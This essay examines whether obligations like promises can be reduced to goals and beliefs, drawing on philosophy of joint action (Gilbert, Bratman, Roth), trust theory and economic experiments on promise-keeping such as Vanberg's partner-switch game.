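If both rules hold, people trust each other exactly where there are commitments, and Ann cannot cancel hers without betraying Ben's trust. The rules make more sense as aims for a designer than as descriptions of people. In Singh's own car insurance example, a commitment makes up for a lack of trust. A driver may go to an approved mechanic he knows nothing about because the insurer has committed to put things right if the repair goes badly.

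Trust can also exist without a commitment. Singh calls trust misplaced when the trusted person fails to deliver, and notes that someone who never made a commitment "cannot be faulted for noncompliance". But Singh also describes failing someone who has already done their part as tantamount to betraying their trust. These remarks are consistent only if betrayal requires a commitment as well as trust. If so, Ben's trust alone cannot explain his complaint.

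### Counting kept and broken commitments

Singh's approach makes trust easier to estimate, because what people write contains evidence of their commitments. Kalia (2014), in *The Semantic Interpretation of Trust in Multiagent Interactions*, describes a model that counts good and bad experiences. If eight of a buyer's ten deals with a seller succeed from the seller's point of view, the seller's trust in the buyer is 0.8. For each person, the model learns how trusting she is to begin with, how much weight she gives to kept and broken commitments, and how she treats neutral outcomes.

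To train the model, Kalia asked 30 computer science students to read 33 emails from the energy company Enron, in which people made, kept or broke commitments, and rate the trust between senders and receivers from 0 to 1. Because kept and broken commitments were rare in the emails, Kalia added 28 invented sentences about them. The model learned from some of the ratings and predicted the others, but Kalia gives no figure for how close the predictions were. The students were also judging strangers' trust from a few messages and had nothing at stake themselves.

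In a second study, which is more relevant to the dispute, thirty people played a game in which they negotiated and exchanged coloured tiles, and reported their trust in their opponents before and after each round. In preliminary results, whether a commitment was kept affected trust more than whether a goal was achieved. This result is consistent both with people caring about what others owe them as well as about getting what they want, and with people caring only about prediction. A player can miss a goal through bad luck, so a broken commitment is better evidence of how the opponent will behave in the next round.

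### Let down or betrayed

Philosophers usually separate trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something to happen means planning as if it will, which a person can do despite having doubts. People rely on alarm clocks, but an alarm clock that breaks does not betray them. Annette Baier held that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

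The distinction is a problem for theories that base trust on self-interest. Russell Hardin proposed that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep their relationship with us. The Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women working for him well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about sexually. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Baier explained the distinction by saying that trust relies on the other person's goodwill.

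Suppose a reductionist uses this to explain betrayal. Ben predicted that the van would be back by six, and it wasn't. He could feel the same about a late train. But if he also expected Ann to return the van because she cared about him, he learns that she cares less than he thought, which explains why it hurts more than a late train. This doesn't yet explain betrayal, because a confidence trickster also relies on his victim's goodwill. If she decides to keep her money, he has misjudged her, but she hasn't betrayed him. Zac Cogley, who argues that trust is a type of belief, makes this point with the example of the fraudster Bernard Madoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cogley's solution is that someone who trusts believes that the other person *owes* him goodwill, which the trickster does not believe of his victim. Trust is still a belief on this account, but it is a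 belief about an obligation.

The reductionist can try to avoid the word "owes" by adding that Ann deliberately led Ben to expect the van, that she knew he would plan around it, and that he did not trick or pressure her. These conditions exclude the trickster and the person who wrongly imagines that Ann is fond of him and will look after his dog. They may even pick out the right cases, but they leave out part of what Ben feels at seven o'clock. He thinks Ann had no right to raise a hope and then dash it, which again brings in the concept of obligation.

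Betrayal may be too strong a test in any case. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many philosophers have ignored Baier's qualification, "or at least let down". An author who promises a journal a paper and doesn't write it lets the editor down. If she writes it but sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because the arrangement required some loyalty. By this standard, Ann only lets Ben down when she takes the removal job. If they ran a removal firm together and she took the van to work for a competitor, he could call it betrayal.

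The same paper separates the act of trusting from the attitude. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab her partner's hand while doubting that he will keep his grip, and soldiers may surrender although they are fairly sure the enemy will shoot them. The paper counts both as acts of trust, although the climber and the soldiers lack the confidence that Castelfranchi and Falcone measure and the belief in conformity that Jones requires. It argues that they are doing more than relying on others for lack of choice, because trust is reliance within a joint enterprise, in which each person is *supposed* to do her part. If the climber's partner lets go, he has let her down even if she expected it. He need not have promised to hold on, so if he was supposed to, the requirement must come from their climbing together.

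## Does acting together create obligations by itself?

If a climber is obliged to hold on for his partner even though he never promised to, then climbing together was apparently enough to create the obligation. Gilbert (1990) argues in *Walking Together* that acting together always creates such obligations, while Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that people can act together without owing each other anything.

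### Jack and Sue

Gilbert imagines that Sue is walking alone along a road when Jack starts walking beside her. Each would like to go on walking in the other's company, but neither knows that the other wants this, so they aren't yet out for a walk together. Gilbert then supposes that both goals are common knowledge, and even that Jack and Sue have told each other their goals.

Suppose Jack now absent-mindedly draws ahead. Given what he wants, this is foolish, and Sue can predict that he will slow down once he notices. But according to Gilbert, she isn't yet entitled to tell him off. If they were really out for a walk together, she could say "You are going to have to slow down!" and both would understand that she had the right to say it. Sue can use their shared goals and common knowledge to predict what Jack will do, but these don't give her the right to demand that he do it.

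This is a direct argument against defining obligations by goals and mutual beliefs, but it relies on a strange case. Most people who had told each other that they wanted to keep walking together would think they were now doing so. Gilbert rules this out by supposing that Jack and Sue take each other's words completely literally. It is hard to be sure what such people could justifiably complain about.

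Gilbert thinks Jack and Sue lack a *joint commitment*. They would have one if Jack asked to join Sue and she said that would be nice, because each would then have openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other. Both would become committed at the same moment, and neither could undo the commitment alone. This differs from an exchange of promises, in which one person might be bound before the other.

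Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, builds her definitions on this idea. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which roughly means that their combined behaviour should resemble that of one person with that goal. They act together when each, in light of this commitment, acts to help fulfil it.

In Gilbert's example, Marta and José are walking to the bank and José suddenly stops. Marta can demand that he carry on and rebuke him for stopping, but it isn't obvious that a bystander can do either. For Gilbert, "José owes Marta his continuing to walk" means just that Marta has the standing to make these demands and rebukes. She has it because she and José together settled what each of them ought to do. If José announces that he is going home, he is still at fault, because he should have got her agreement first.

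Suppose Marta and José each secretly hope to fail. She plans to start a quarrel halfway, and he plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert says they still have the collective goal of reaching the bank, because a joint commitment isn't made of personal goals. A joint persistent goal would never have existed. The same reasoning applies to Ann's promise about the van. She is still committed at half past three because Ben has not agreed to end the commitment. Carassa, Colombetti and Morganti (2008), in *The Role of Joint Commitment in Intersubjectivity*, add that an accepted promise binds both sides, so if Bob promises to visit Ann tomorrow evening, she has to be at home to receive him.

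### Bratman's five conditions

Bratman begins with one person's plans. If he plans to visit his sister in Boston next month, he has to buy a ticket there, and he can't also buy one to Paris for the same days. He then asks what two people need in order to share an intention to travel to Boston together:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. To avoid circularity, "together" here requires no more than, say, being on the same plane.
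2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. This rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will last, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

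None of these conditions includes an obligation. Bratman relies instead on the ordinary requirement to be consistent and to take the means to one's ends. If Ann intends that she and Ben both get to Boston, and knows he can't manage his luggage, she is irrational if she doesn't help him. Showing that she also wrongs him takes a further argument.

Obligations can support the fourth condition. The travellers' intentions may depend on each other because they have exchanged promises, but also because the trip would be no fun alone, or because each needs the other's help to board. Bratman thinks that obligations often accompany shared activity, particularly when people have given assurances or encouraged others to rely on them. But a string quartet can coordinate well because each player intends that they play the piece, even if the players are followers of Ayn Rand who insist that they have "no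 obligations" to each other.

Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so people might sometimes act together through joint commitments instead. He argues that his account is the better explanation because it relies on a capacity for planning that people need anyway.

*Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) distinguishes an explanatory side of the everyday idea, about how people manage to act together, from a normative side, about what they then owe each other. Bratman argues that Gilbert reads the normative side into the explanatory one. If Marta and José both intend to give up, their intentions explain why the walk breaks down, while a collective goal that neither of them personally holds does not directly explain anything they do. Their agreement may still justify criticism, but showing this requires defending a moral principle. Bratman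 therefore supports a limited version of the explanatory claim, but he is not trying to reduce obligations to intentions, and his account does not help define "owes" in terms of goals and beliefs.

### Which partner is more reliable?

*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (Gilbert) replies with a story about a customer who wants humanlike creatures to carry tables and play quartets. The customer worries that a creature built to Bratman's design could change its mind and walk off, and that giving it a moral sense wouldn't help if it then adopted Ayn Rand's views. Creatures built to Gilbert's design know that they can't cancel a joint commitment alone and that the others may rebuke them for breaking it.

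The customer chooses Gilbert's firm, but the comparison overstates the advantage of its design. A creature that knows it ought to stay can still leave, just as a creature with a moral sense may or may not act on it. How often it leaves depends on how much it cares about its commitments and about rebukes. The definite advantage of Gilbert's design is that, after a desertion, the remaining players can recognise that the deserter has broken a commitment to them.

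Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, finds that participants must behave in nearly the same way under Bratman's and Gilbert's theories while the activity lasts: they must help each other, be flexible about their roles and persist through difficulty. But any participant can end a shared intention, as Bratman describes it, by dropping her own part of it, whereas Gilbert's joint commitment ends only when the parties fulfil it or agree to end it.

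Smith also disputes Bratman's charge that joint commitment is a mysterious extra ingredient, because people can create one through the familiar act of making an agreement. Like having promised, being jointly committed consists of a past act and the fact that nobody has since fulfilled or rescinded the commitment. A program could easily track that. But this account reduces joint commitment to goals and beliefs only if someone can explain agreement without appealing to obligation.

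### Roth's middle position

*Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (Roth 2004) distinguishes two commitments that people have when they act together. The first is a *participatory* commitment to the activity. If two people are driving to Las Vegas and only one can drive, the one who can drive contradicts herself if she says, "We're going by car, but I won't drive." Her own intentions are enough to explain the contradiction.

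The second is what Roth calls a *contralateral* commitment, such as Jack's commitment to Sue to keep pace with her. Roth doubts that the moral principles Bratman relies on, such as Scanlon's principle of fidelity, can account for it. That principle applies when one person deliberately gives an assurance that another wants, but friends often walk together without wanting or giving any, and Sue can still complain if Jack doesn't keep pace. Yet Roth thinks Gilbert makes the commitment too strict, because someone with a reason to leave may sometimes do so without permission, even if the reason wouldn't excuse breaking a promise.

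Roth proposes that people acting together can act directly on each other's intentions, much as a person acts on her own earlier decision. This gives each of them some authority over the other, which neither has over a stranger. In *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, Roth (2014) explains why a simpler account built from individual intentions fails. If Jack intends to walk provided that Sue does, and she intends to walk provided that he does, neither has yet decided to walk. Bratman's fourth condition avoids this problem because it makes whether each intention persists depend on the other person, without making the intention itself conditional.

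### Leaving at will, torture and threats

Gilbert allows that partners can agree to let each other leave at will. In one example, Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk on together for "as long as that suits them both". When Patty says she is stopping, Fred has no grounds for complaint, because each was ready from the start to end the commitment whenever the other wanted. They may still owe each other smaller things while the walk lasts, such as keeping pace.

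Gilbert has more trouble than Bratman accommodating partners who disclaim all obligations. Bratman can accept that the players in his quartet are playing together without obligations, as they insist. Gilbert would have to say either that they are jointly committed despite their denials or that they aren't really playing together, and neither option is attractive.

He also asks whether people who torture someone together owe it to each other to do their parts. Gilbert answers that they do, but not morally. One torturer has the standing to demand that the other continue, although he shouldn't make the demand and the other shouldn't comply. This explains why criminals accuse an accomplice of letting them down when he backs out. But such an obligation is much weaker than the word suggests. In her reply to Bratman, Gilbert says that these obligations "are not requirements at all", only relations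 between the parties. Bratman can deny that the torturers have any moral duty to each other without contradicting her.

Gilbert likewise treats coercion as a moral problem with a joint commitment, separate from whether the commitment exists. Salomone-Sehr, by contrast, uses a case of coercion in *Cooperation* to argue that shared intentions are not sufficient for cooperation. In the example, Bryn threatens her teammate Azealia into letting her take most of the credit for a goal. They may share an intention to score in exactly that way, but Salomone-Sehr denies that they are cooperating.

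Salomone-Sehr argues that they aren't necessary either. Workers in a large firm can cooperate by doing their jobs, even if they don't care about its profits or know what their work contributes to. In another example, Dominique gives Claude unrequested instructions at a climbing gym because she wants to practise teaching. He would rather be left alone, but follows them to avoid upsetting her. They cooperate without intending the same thing, and Dominique would have no right to rebuke Claude if he politely left.

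Salomone-Sehr defines cooperation as activities that interlock in the service of a common purpose without undermining anyone's agency. This doesn't make cooperation any easier to build from goals and beliefs. The workers rely on the obligations of their jobs to know what to do, and the ban on undermining people's agency resembles the maxim about freedom that Allwood and colleagues put under ethical consideration. The climbing example counts against Gilbert if she has to treat it as acting together. If Dominique were holding Claude's rope, though, his reliance on her would give her a strong reason not to wander off. That favours Bratman's view that the obligation comes from reliance.

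### Notice or permission?

Gilbert and Bratman mostly rely on their own sense of what such people owe each other. In *Normativity in joint action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar put similar cases to American adults recruited online. In one study, 153 people read about Will, whose car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, helps push for a few seconds, or offers to help and pushes for many minutes. In both versions where he helps, he then leaves without a word. Participants rated how obliged Alexander was to tell Will that he was leaving, from 0 (no obligation) to 6 (total obligation). The median rating was 0 when he walked past, 4 after the brief help and 3.5 after the longer help. Participants did not think he had been more obliged to help in those two versions than when he walked past, so the duty to give notice wasn't just part of a general duty to help.

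A right to rebuke was less clear. A study of 160 people measured how far a walker was seen as having the right to rebuke a companion who walked away. The median rating was 0 when the two had just walked side by side, and only 1 when they had spotted each other and chatted.

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, then tested Gilbert's claim that nobody can withdraw without the others' agreement. They gave each of 214 adults one of four versions of the walk and asked whether the person who left had to seek permission. The table gives the median ratings, again on a scale from 0 to 6.

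| The two walkers | How far were they acting together? | Did the one who left have to seek permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Walk side by side without any contact | 1 | 0 |
| Spot each other and chat | 2.5 | 0 |
| Also laugh and keep pace | 4 | 1 |
| Exchange promises | 4 | 3 |

A duty to seek permission seems to be linked more to promising than to walking together, although the difference between the last two rows fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, 192 adults all read the version with the chat, and the median was 5 for a duty to give notice and 1 for a duty to seek permission.

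Guido Löhr objected that the questions were worded differently. Participants rated whether the walker "should" give notice but whether she "has to" seek permission, and someone can think that people should vote in local elections without thinking that they have to. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) report further experiments and stand by their view.

These ratings are better evidence of an obligation than of a mere expectation, because readers rated giving notice on a scale that was explicitly about obligation. But they don't show that acting together creates the obligation. The walkers judged to owe notice had also greeted each other and talked, so readers may have been thinking of good manners, which Bratman already counts among the moral pressures on people who act together. The pattern also resembles that of a joint persistent goal, which requires notice but not permission.

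### When both partners have secretly given up

*Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) tested Gilbert's more surprising claim that a shared intention can survive after the people who share it have abandoned it. In the first experiment, 92 people read one of three stories about Ned and Olive on a hill. In one, they plan to hike to the top. In another, they make the same plan, but each secretly decides to go only halfway. In the third, they are hiking separately. Each story ends with Olive telling a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill."

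Readers rated the accuracy of her statement from 1 to 5. The average was 4.56 for the ordinary plan but 2.43 when both had secretly given up, no higher than the 2.86 for separate hikers. Ratings of whether the two had a commitment to reach the top fell from 4.08 to 2.43. A second experiment, in which Olive said "We will walk to the top of the hill", gave similar results. Gilbert's theory predicts that a secret change of mind makes no difference.

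In a third experiment, 63 people read about a five-set tennis match that both players had secretly decided to cut short. They rated "We are playing a 5-set match" nearly as accurate as before (3.47 compared with 3.88), but the rating for commitment fell from 3.70 to 2.83. The accuracy result fits Gilbert's theory, though the sentence describes a match in progress and could be true whatever the players now intend.

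Ratings of *obligation* did not differ reliably between the stories in any of the experiments, even between people with a joint plan and people hiking separately. Michael and Butterfill suspect that the word was too strong for a casual outing. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether walkers owe each other anything milder, such as a warning. Both partners had also given up, so neither was relying on the other to finish. A better test for Ann's case would have only one partner change her mind.

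In *Joint Action at the Roots of Ethical Cognition* (2025), Butterfill and Michael suggest, more speculatively, that joint action helps people converge on what feels wrong and uphold norm-like patterns of behaviour without needing explicit principles. If so, acting together could help produce moral norms even if it doesn't create an obligation on every occasion.

### Children whose partner stops playing

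Developmental psychologists have studied how children react when a partner leaves, which avoids asking them what "obligation" means. Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009) had an adult either agree with a child to play a game together or join in with what the child was doing without an agreement. When the adult stopped, three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her to resume, more often if there had been an agreement. Two-year-olds made no such distinction. In a second study, the experimenters tempted three- and four-year-olds away from the game. Children who had agreed to play more often acknowledged that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her a toy.

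A child's attempt to bring a partner back is weak evidence of obligation, because a child who merely expected more play would do the same. A child's acknowledgement that she is leaving is better evidence, because she is the one who wants to go, but it could also be a learned courtesy.

Ulrike Kachel and colleagues (2018) came closer to separating obligation from expectation. They had pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game, which then stopped because one child deliberately quit, didn't know how to play, or had broken equipment. The other child protested when the partner quit, tried to teach a partner who didn't know how to play, and blamed the equipment when it broke. The game stopped in all three cases, so a disappointed expectation alone doesn't explain the different reactions. The children seem to have held the partner who quit responsible for failing to do something she was supposed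 to do.

However, all of these pairs had first agreed to play, and in Gräfenhain's studies the agreement made the difference. The children's behaviour is therefore good evidence that they think agreements create obligations, but not that they think playing together does so by itself.

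## Do people keep promises because of what others expect?

The children who protested when a partner quit had all first agreed to play. An agreement contains a promise and also leads the other person to expect that it will be kept. Economists have tried to separate the effects of the two in laboratory games where people earn more by breaking a promise and nobody can punish them for it.

The *expectation-based* explanation is that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone, and that a promise matters only because it raises that person's expectations. A promisor cannot see those expectations, so she acts on a second-order belief, a belief about what the other person believes. The *commitment-based* explanation is that she keeps her word because she gave it, whatever the other person expects. If the expectation-based explanation is right, second-order beliefs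 and an ordinary dislike of guilt are enough to explain why people keep promises, so the explanatory reduction succeeds in the case that looked hardest.

### A game in which breaking a promise pays

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a game. Player A can stay out, which gives each player $5, or go in. If A goes in, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10 and A $12, but A gets nothing if the die shows a one. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the money or rolled a one.

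Rolling is worth $10 to A on average. Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers a roll, from 0 to 1. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars, and feels guilty in proportion to that amount if she keeps the money:

B's payoff from keeping the money = 14 − γ × 10τ

Here γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt. She rolls if this payoff is below the $10 she gets from rolling. If γ is 0.5, for example, she rolls only when τ is above 0.8, and if γ is below 0.4 she never rolls. The formula has no term for promises, so a promise can affect B's choice only by raising τ. Charness and Dufwenberg call this motive *guilt aversion*.

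In some sessions, each B could first write A a message. Many promised to roll, though one who wrote "You have my word" then kept the $14. When Bs could write, 28 of 42 (67%) rolled, compared with 20 of 45 (44%) without messages. Messages from A to B did not raise the rate, which was 39%. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, messages from B raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Across both versions with messages from B, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, while 14 of the 43 who made no promise rolled.

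After the players chose, the experimenters asked the As to guess what share of Bs had rolled, and asked the Bs to guess the average answer of the As who had gone in. They paid $5 for a guess within five percentage points. In the $5 version with messages from B, the Bs who rolled guessed 73% on average and those who kept the money guessed 45%. The Bs who rolled guessed higher on average in all five versions of the experiment, as guilt aversion predicts.

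Charness and Dufwenberg also argue against the idea that people simply have a fixed aversion to lying. Such an aversion would not explain why guesses predict rolling, or why people roll when they have had no chance to lie. Among Bs with the same guesses, those who could send messages were no more likely to roll than those who only received them. People also bluff at poker without feeling guilty, because nobody expects honesty in the game.

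However, the Bs decided for themselves whether to promise, and they gave their guesses after choosing. A B who had decided to roll may have assumed that A expected it, in which case her choice shaped her belief. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that they cannot rule this out. The promises also fit their theory less well than the guesses do. Bs who promised rolled more than twice as often as those who did not, but their average guess was only about eight points higher (63% compared with 55%).

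*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a replication of the original experiment using a double-blind procedure, designed to stop participants from worrying about what an onlooker might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Concern for reputation is therefore an unlikely explanation for why people keep promises, but the results don't distinguish guilt aversion from a commitment to one's word.

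### Switching partners after the promise

A promise normally comes with the expectation it creates. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate them:

1. Two students exchange short messages before either knows which of them will make the decision. Most promise to roll.
2. The computer picks one of them as the "dictator", who chooses between keeping €14 and rolling. The payoffs match those in the earlier game, but nobody can stay out.
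3. In half the pairs, the computer replaces the other student, the recipient, with a recipient from another pair.
4. The computer tells the dictator about the switch and lets her read the new recipient's earlier messages. It tells the recipient nothing.
5. The dictator chooses, and then guesses what the recipient expected.

Suppose Dana promises Eli that she will roll, but the computer then pairs her with Finn, who received the same promise from somebody else. Finn doesn't know about the switch, so he expects as much as Eli would have. The design holds the recipient's expectations fixed and changes only whether Dana is the one who promised. Dana should treat Finn as she would have treated Eli if she cares only about not disappointing people, but she should treat Eli better if she cares about keeping her word to him.

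Vanberg's 192 students in Jena, Germany, made 768 decisions. Dictators who had made a promise and still had the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but now had a partner who had received a promise from someone else rolled 54% of the time, and the difference went the same way in all six sessions. The two groups' second-order beliefs were similar, averaging 0.80 and 0.76 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1.

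Expectations made little difference among dictators with new partners. Those who had made a promise thought recipients expected more if another dictator had promised them something (0.76 compared with 0.62), but they rolled at almost the same rate either way (54% and 52%). Dictators who had made no promise also rolled about half the time. Rolling was therefore about 20 percentage points more common when dictators had promised their current recipient, but no more common when they had promised someone else.

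### The same promise with different expectations

The switch also changes who raised the hopes, since Dana raised Eli's but had nothing to do with Finn's. If people feel guilty only about disappointing hopes they have raised, Vanberg's results would follow even if nobody cared about keeping promises as such.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, make this objection and reverse the design, holding the promise fixed and changing the expectation. In their game, the dictator sends a message, and the recipient either leaves, in which case each gets $2, or stays. The computer then selects either a reliable device, which lets the dictator pay with probability 5/6, or an unreliable one, which lets her pay with probability 1/6. Both players learn which device is in use, but only the dictator learns whether she can pay. If she can, she gives the recipient between $0 and $12,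 at a cost to herself of up to $4. After the same promise, the recipient may therefore expect a good deal of money or very little, depending on the device.

Among 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, dictators who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference between devices was statistically clear for these dictators but not for those who had not promised. Each dictator chose for both devices, which may have prompted some to vary their answers. However, Ederer and Stremitzer report that a separate experiment, which Stremitzer also helped to run, found similar results without asking the same person to choose for both.

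Expectations therefore matter only a little after a promise. Dictators guessed that the recipients they had promised expected about $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. That is a drop of more than four-fifths, but the actual payment fell by less than a tenth.

A defender of the expectation-based explanation can reply that promisors might feel guilty about disappointing a different expectation, that they will keep their promise *if they can*. The device changed this expectation much less, with dictators' beliefs about it averaging 0.72 and 0.64. Ederer and Stremitzer mention this form of guilt in a footnote. Such guilt would explain the small effect, but it also makes the two explanations more similar, because the recipient now expects the dictator to keep her word.

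### Results that point both ways

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied promises and expectations together. They ran Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome and told them the chance of a partner switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients who had received a promise expected less when a switch was likely, presumably because they trusted a stranger less to honour it. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2023), in *Promises and partner-switch*, added the partner switch to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only B can send a message and A can stay out. Their 226 students, also in Rome, made 691 decisions about whether to roll.

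The table shows how often people who had promised to roll did so.

| Experiment | Recipient has her promise | Recipient has someone else's promise | Recipient has no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2018), 75% chance of a switch | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2018), 25% chance of a switch | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2023), one-way messages | 74% | 70% | 59% |

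In the top two rows, it matters who made the promise, as the commitment-based explanation predicts. In the bottom two, people honour a stranger's promise about as often as their own, and more often than they roll for someone who was promised nothing. This supports the expectation-based explanation. But the 2018 experiment also tested that explanation directly. People keeping their own promises faced higher expectations when a switch was unlikely, yet they rolled slightly less often than when a switch was more likely (51% compared with 58%), which does not fit Ederer and Stremitzer's result.

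The 2023 study suggests that Vanberg's students were keeping agreements. They could write back and forth, and either of them might end up deciding, so they could exchange promises. In the one-way game, only B can make a promise. *Promises or Agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a further experiment that supports a related prediction, that people are most inclined to keep a promise when the other person has promised in return.

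This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the third row, where the students also wrote back and forth. That row's result may be due to chance, because its last two figures come from only 47 and 21 decisions. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021), an earlier version of the 2023 study, also raises the possibility that norms differ between Germany and Rome. But the students in the second row were in Rome too, and they behaved much like Vanberg's.

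The bottom row doesn't rule out obligation either. A player who reads a stranger's promise to her new partner learns that the partner expects her to roll, but also that somebody told him she would. She may honour the promise because she thinks he is entitled to it, as a shop assistant might honour a discount that a colleague offered a customer. Switching partners cannot separate this motive from a wish not to disappoint him.

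Part of the apparent effect of promising may come from who chooses to promise. In the 2023 experiment, when the new partner had received no promise, players who had promised somebody else rolled 59% of the time, compared with 39% for players who had promised nobody. Ismayilov and Potters, whose work the study reviews, argue that cooperative people are more likely to make promises, and that promises do not make people trustworthy. Students in Vanberg's experiment did not show this pattern. Those who had promised were no more generous to other people's partners than those who hadn't.

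The form of the promise also seems to matter. Charness and Dufwenberg later gave Bs a ready-made promise that they could send or withhold, and it changed neither beliefs nor behaviour. Both explanations fit this result. Perhaps nobody believed the ready-made promise, or perhaps sending it didn't feel like giving one's word.

### Can a preference for keeping one's word replace the obligation?

Suppose further experiments come down on Vanberg's side. A reductionist can still say that the dictators were pursuing goals, and that one of these goals was to keep their word. Economists can write this as one more term in a dictator's payoff:

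payoff = money − c × (1 if she breaks a promise to this recipient, otherwise 0)

Here c is how much she dislikes breaking her word. The formula can describe what Vanberg's dictators did as simply satisfying their preferences. But it explains less than guilt aversion would, because it already includes the promise, whereas guilt aversion explains promise-keeping through beliefs about beliefs.

Vanberg's results are hard to explain by saying that people just like their actions to match their words. A reductionist might offer that explanation, which doesn't involve obligation, because the researchers who classified the messages counted plain statements such as "I'm going to roll" as promises. A dictator who had told Eli that she would roll made her words false by keeping the money, whether Eli or Finn lost out. Yet dictators with new partners rolled no more often if they had promised than if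 they hadn't. The formula therefore has to record who promised what to whom, which is the information in a social commitment. Outside the laboratory, it would also have to remove the penalty for breaking the promise when the other person releases the promisor. A modeller could list all such conditions without using the word "owe", but would need the rules of promising to know which ones to include.

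Ederer and Stremitzer's own theory needs a similar record of whether the dictator has promised. They multiply the guilt term by a variable that equals 1 if she has and 0 if she hasn't, because expectations seemed to matter only after a promise. They also note that a philosopher might object to treating guilt aversion as a basic motive, on the grounds that people feel guilty about disappointing someone because they already think it would be wrong. Vanberg points out that both explanations allow that people keep promises to avoid guilt, but they disagree about whether the guilt comes from violating beliefs about what *will* happen or about what *should* happen. If it comes from violating beliefs about what should happen, the explanation of the dictator's behaviour includes a belief about what she ought to do.

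None of these formulas defines obligation. If Ann's c is zero, she loses nothing by breaking her promise about the van, but she still owes Ben the van. If her c is worth $50 and the removal job pays $60 more, by the formula she should take the job, and nothing in it represents what she still owes Ben. Guilt aversion can both understate and overstate what someone owes. Ann would feel less guilt if she thought Ben had never expected her back on time, but she would owe him just as much. Charness and Dufwenberg wonder whether authors can sway guilt-averse referees by hinting that they expect a journal to accept their paper. Such a hint might work, but the referees would not owe them an acceptance.

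The reductionist can therefore describe a preference for keeping one's word as a goal, but only by making the promise part of that goal. Pure guilt aversion would be a real explanatory reduction, and the 2023 experiment is the best evidence for it. But in that experiment, as in Vanberg's, the recipients never learned what the other player had chosen. People kept many promises although nobody could have accused them of breaking one, so fear of complaints cannot be their only motive. Because recipients didn't learn of the choices, the experiments also contain no complaints, apologies or excuses that could have shown whether disappointed recipients think the promisor has wronged them.

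## Can an obligation be defined by sanctions or shared expectations?

Ann's feelings about breaking her promise can't define what she owes Ben, because she may not have any. A reductionist must instead define the obligation by what the people around her will do if the van is late, or by what they expect of her. Several researchers have stated such definitions precisely enough to check whether they apply in the right cases and whether they tacitly rely on the idea of obligation.

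### A symbol for things going wrong

In the 1950s, the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation by means of necessity and one extra symbol. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-Andersonian) Attitude*, gives a common version of the definition, which looks like this if V is the extra symbol:

OA = □(¬A → V)

An act A is obligatory if not doing A necessarily brings about V, where V is a violation or a sanction. A is therefore forbidden if doing A necessarily brings about V, and permitted if it is possible to do A without V.

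Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, borrowed heavily from the logic of necessity. But McNamara's *Deontic Logic* points out that whatever is necessary is true, whereas people can fail to do what they must. Anderson's definition allows for such failures. Ann can leave the van across town, and V is then true, which shows at seven o'clock that something has gone wrong. Her goals do not appear in the formula, so the better-paid job doesn't change what she owes.

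The formula has odd consequences if "→" is the ordinary "if … then" of logic. Two and two cannot fail to make four, so the formula makes it obligatory that they do. And if "necessarily" means "however things go from now on", V is settled once Ann is late, so everything becomes obligatory, including singing in the street. Anderson's 1967 version, analysed in Lokhorst's *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (2008), blocks both results with a stricter "if … then" that requires a real connection between not doing A and V. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) also avoids the second result, by using a separate violation symbol for each norm and each agent, so Ann's lateness doesn't settle whether she has also failed to apologise.

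### The gunman

Whether Anderson's definition reduces obligation to something else depends on what V means. Lokhorst gives two readings, "the violation" and "the bad thing". If V means that someone has violated an obligation, the definition is true but circular. On this reading, Ann must return the van if not returning it would violate an obligation. Lobovikov's gloss of the sanction as "some negative consequence for the person who has violated the norm" has the same problem.

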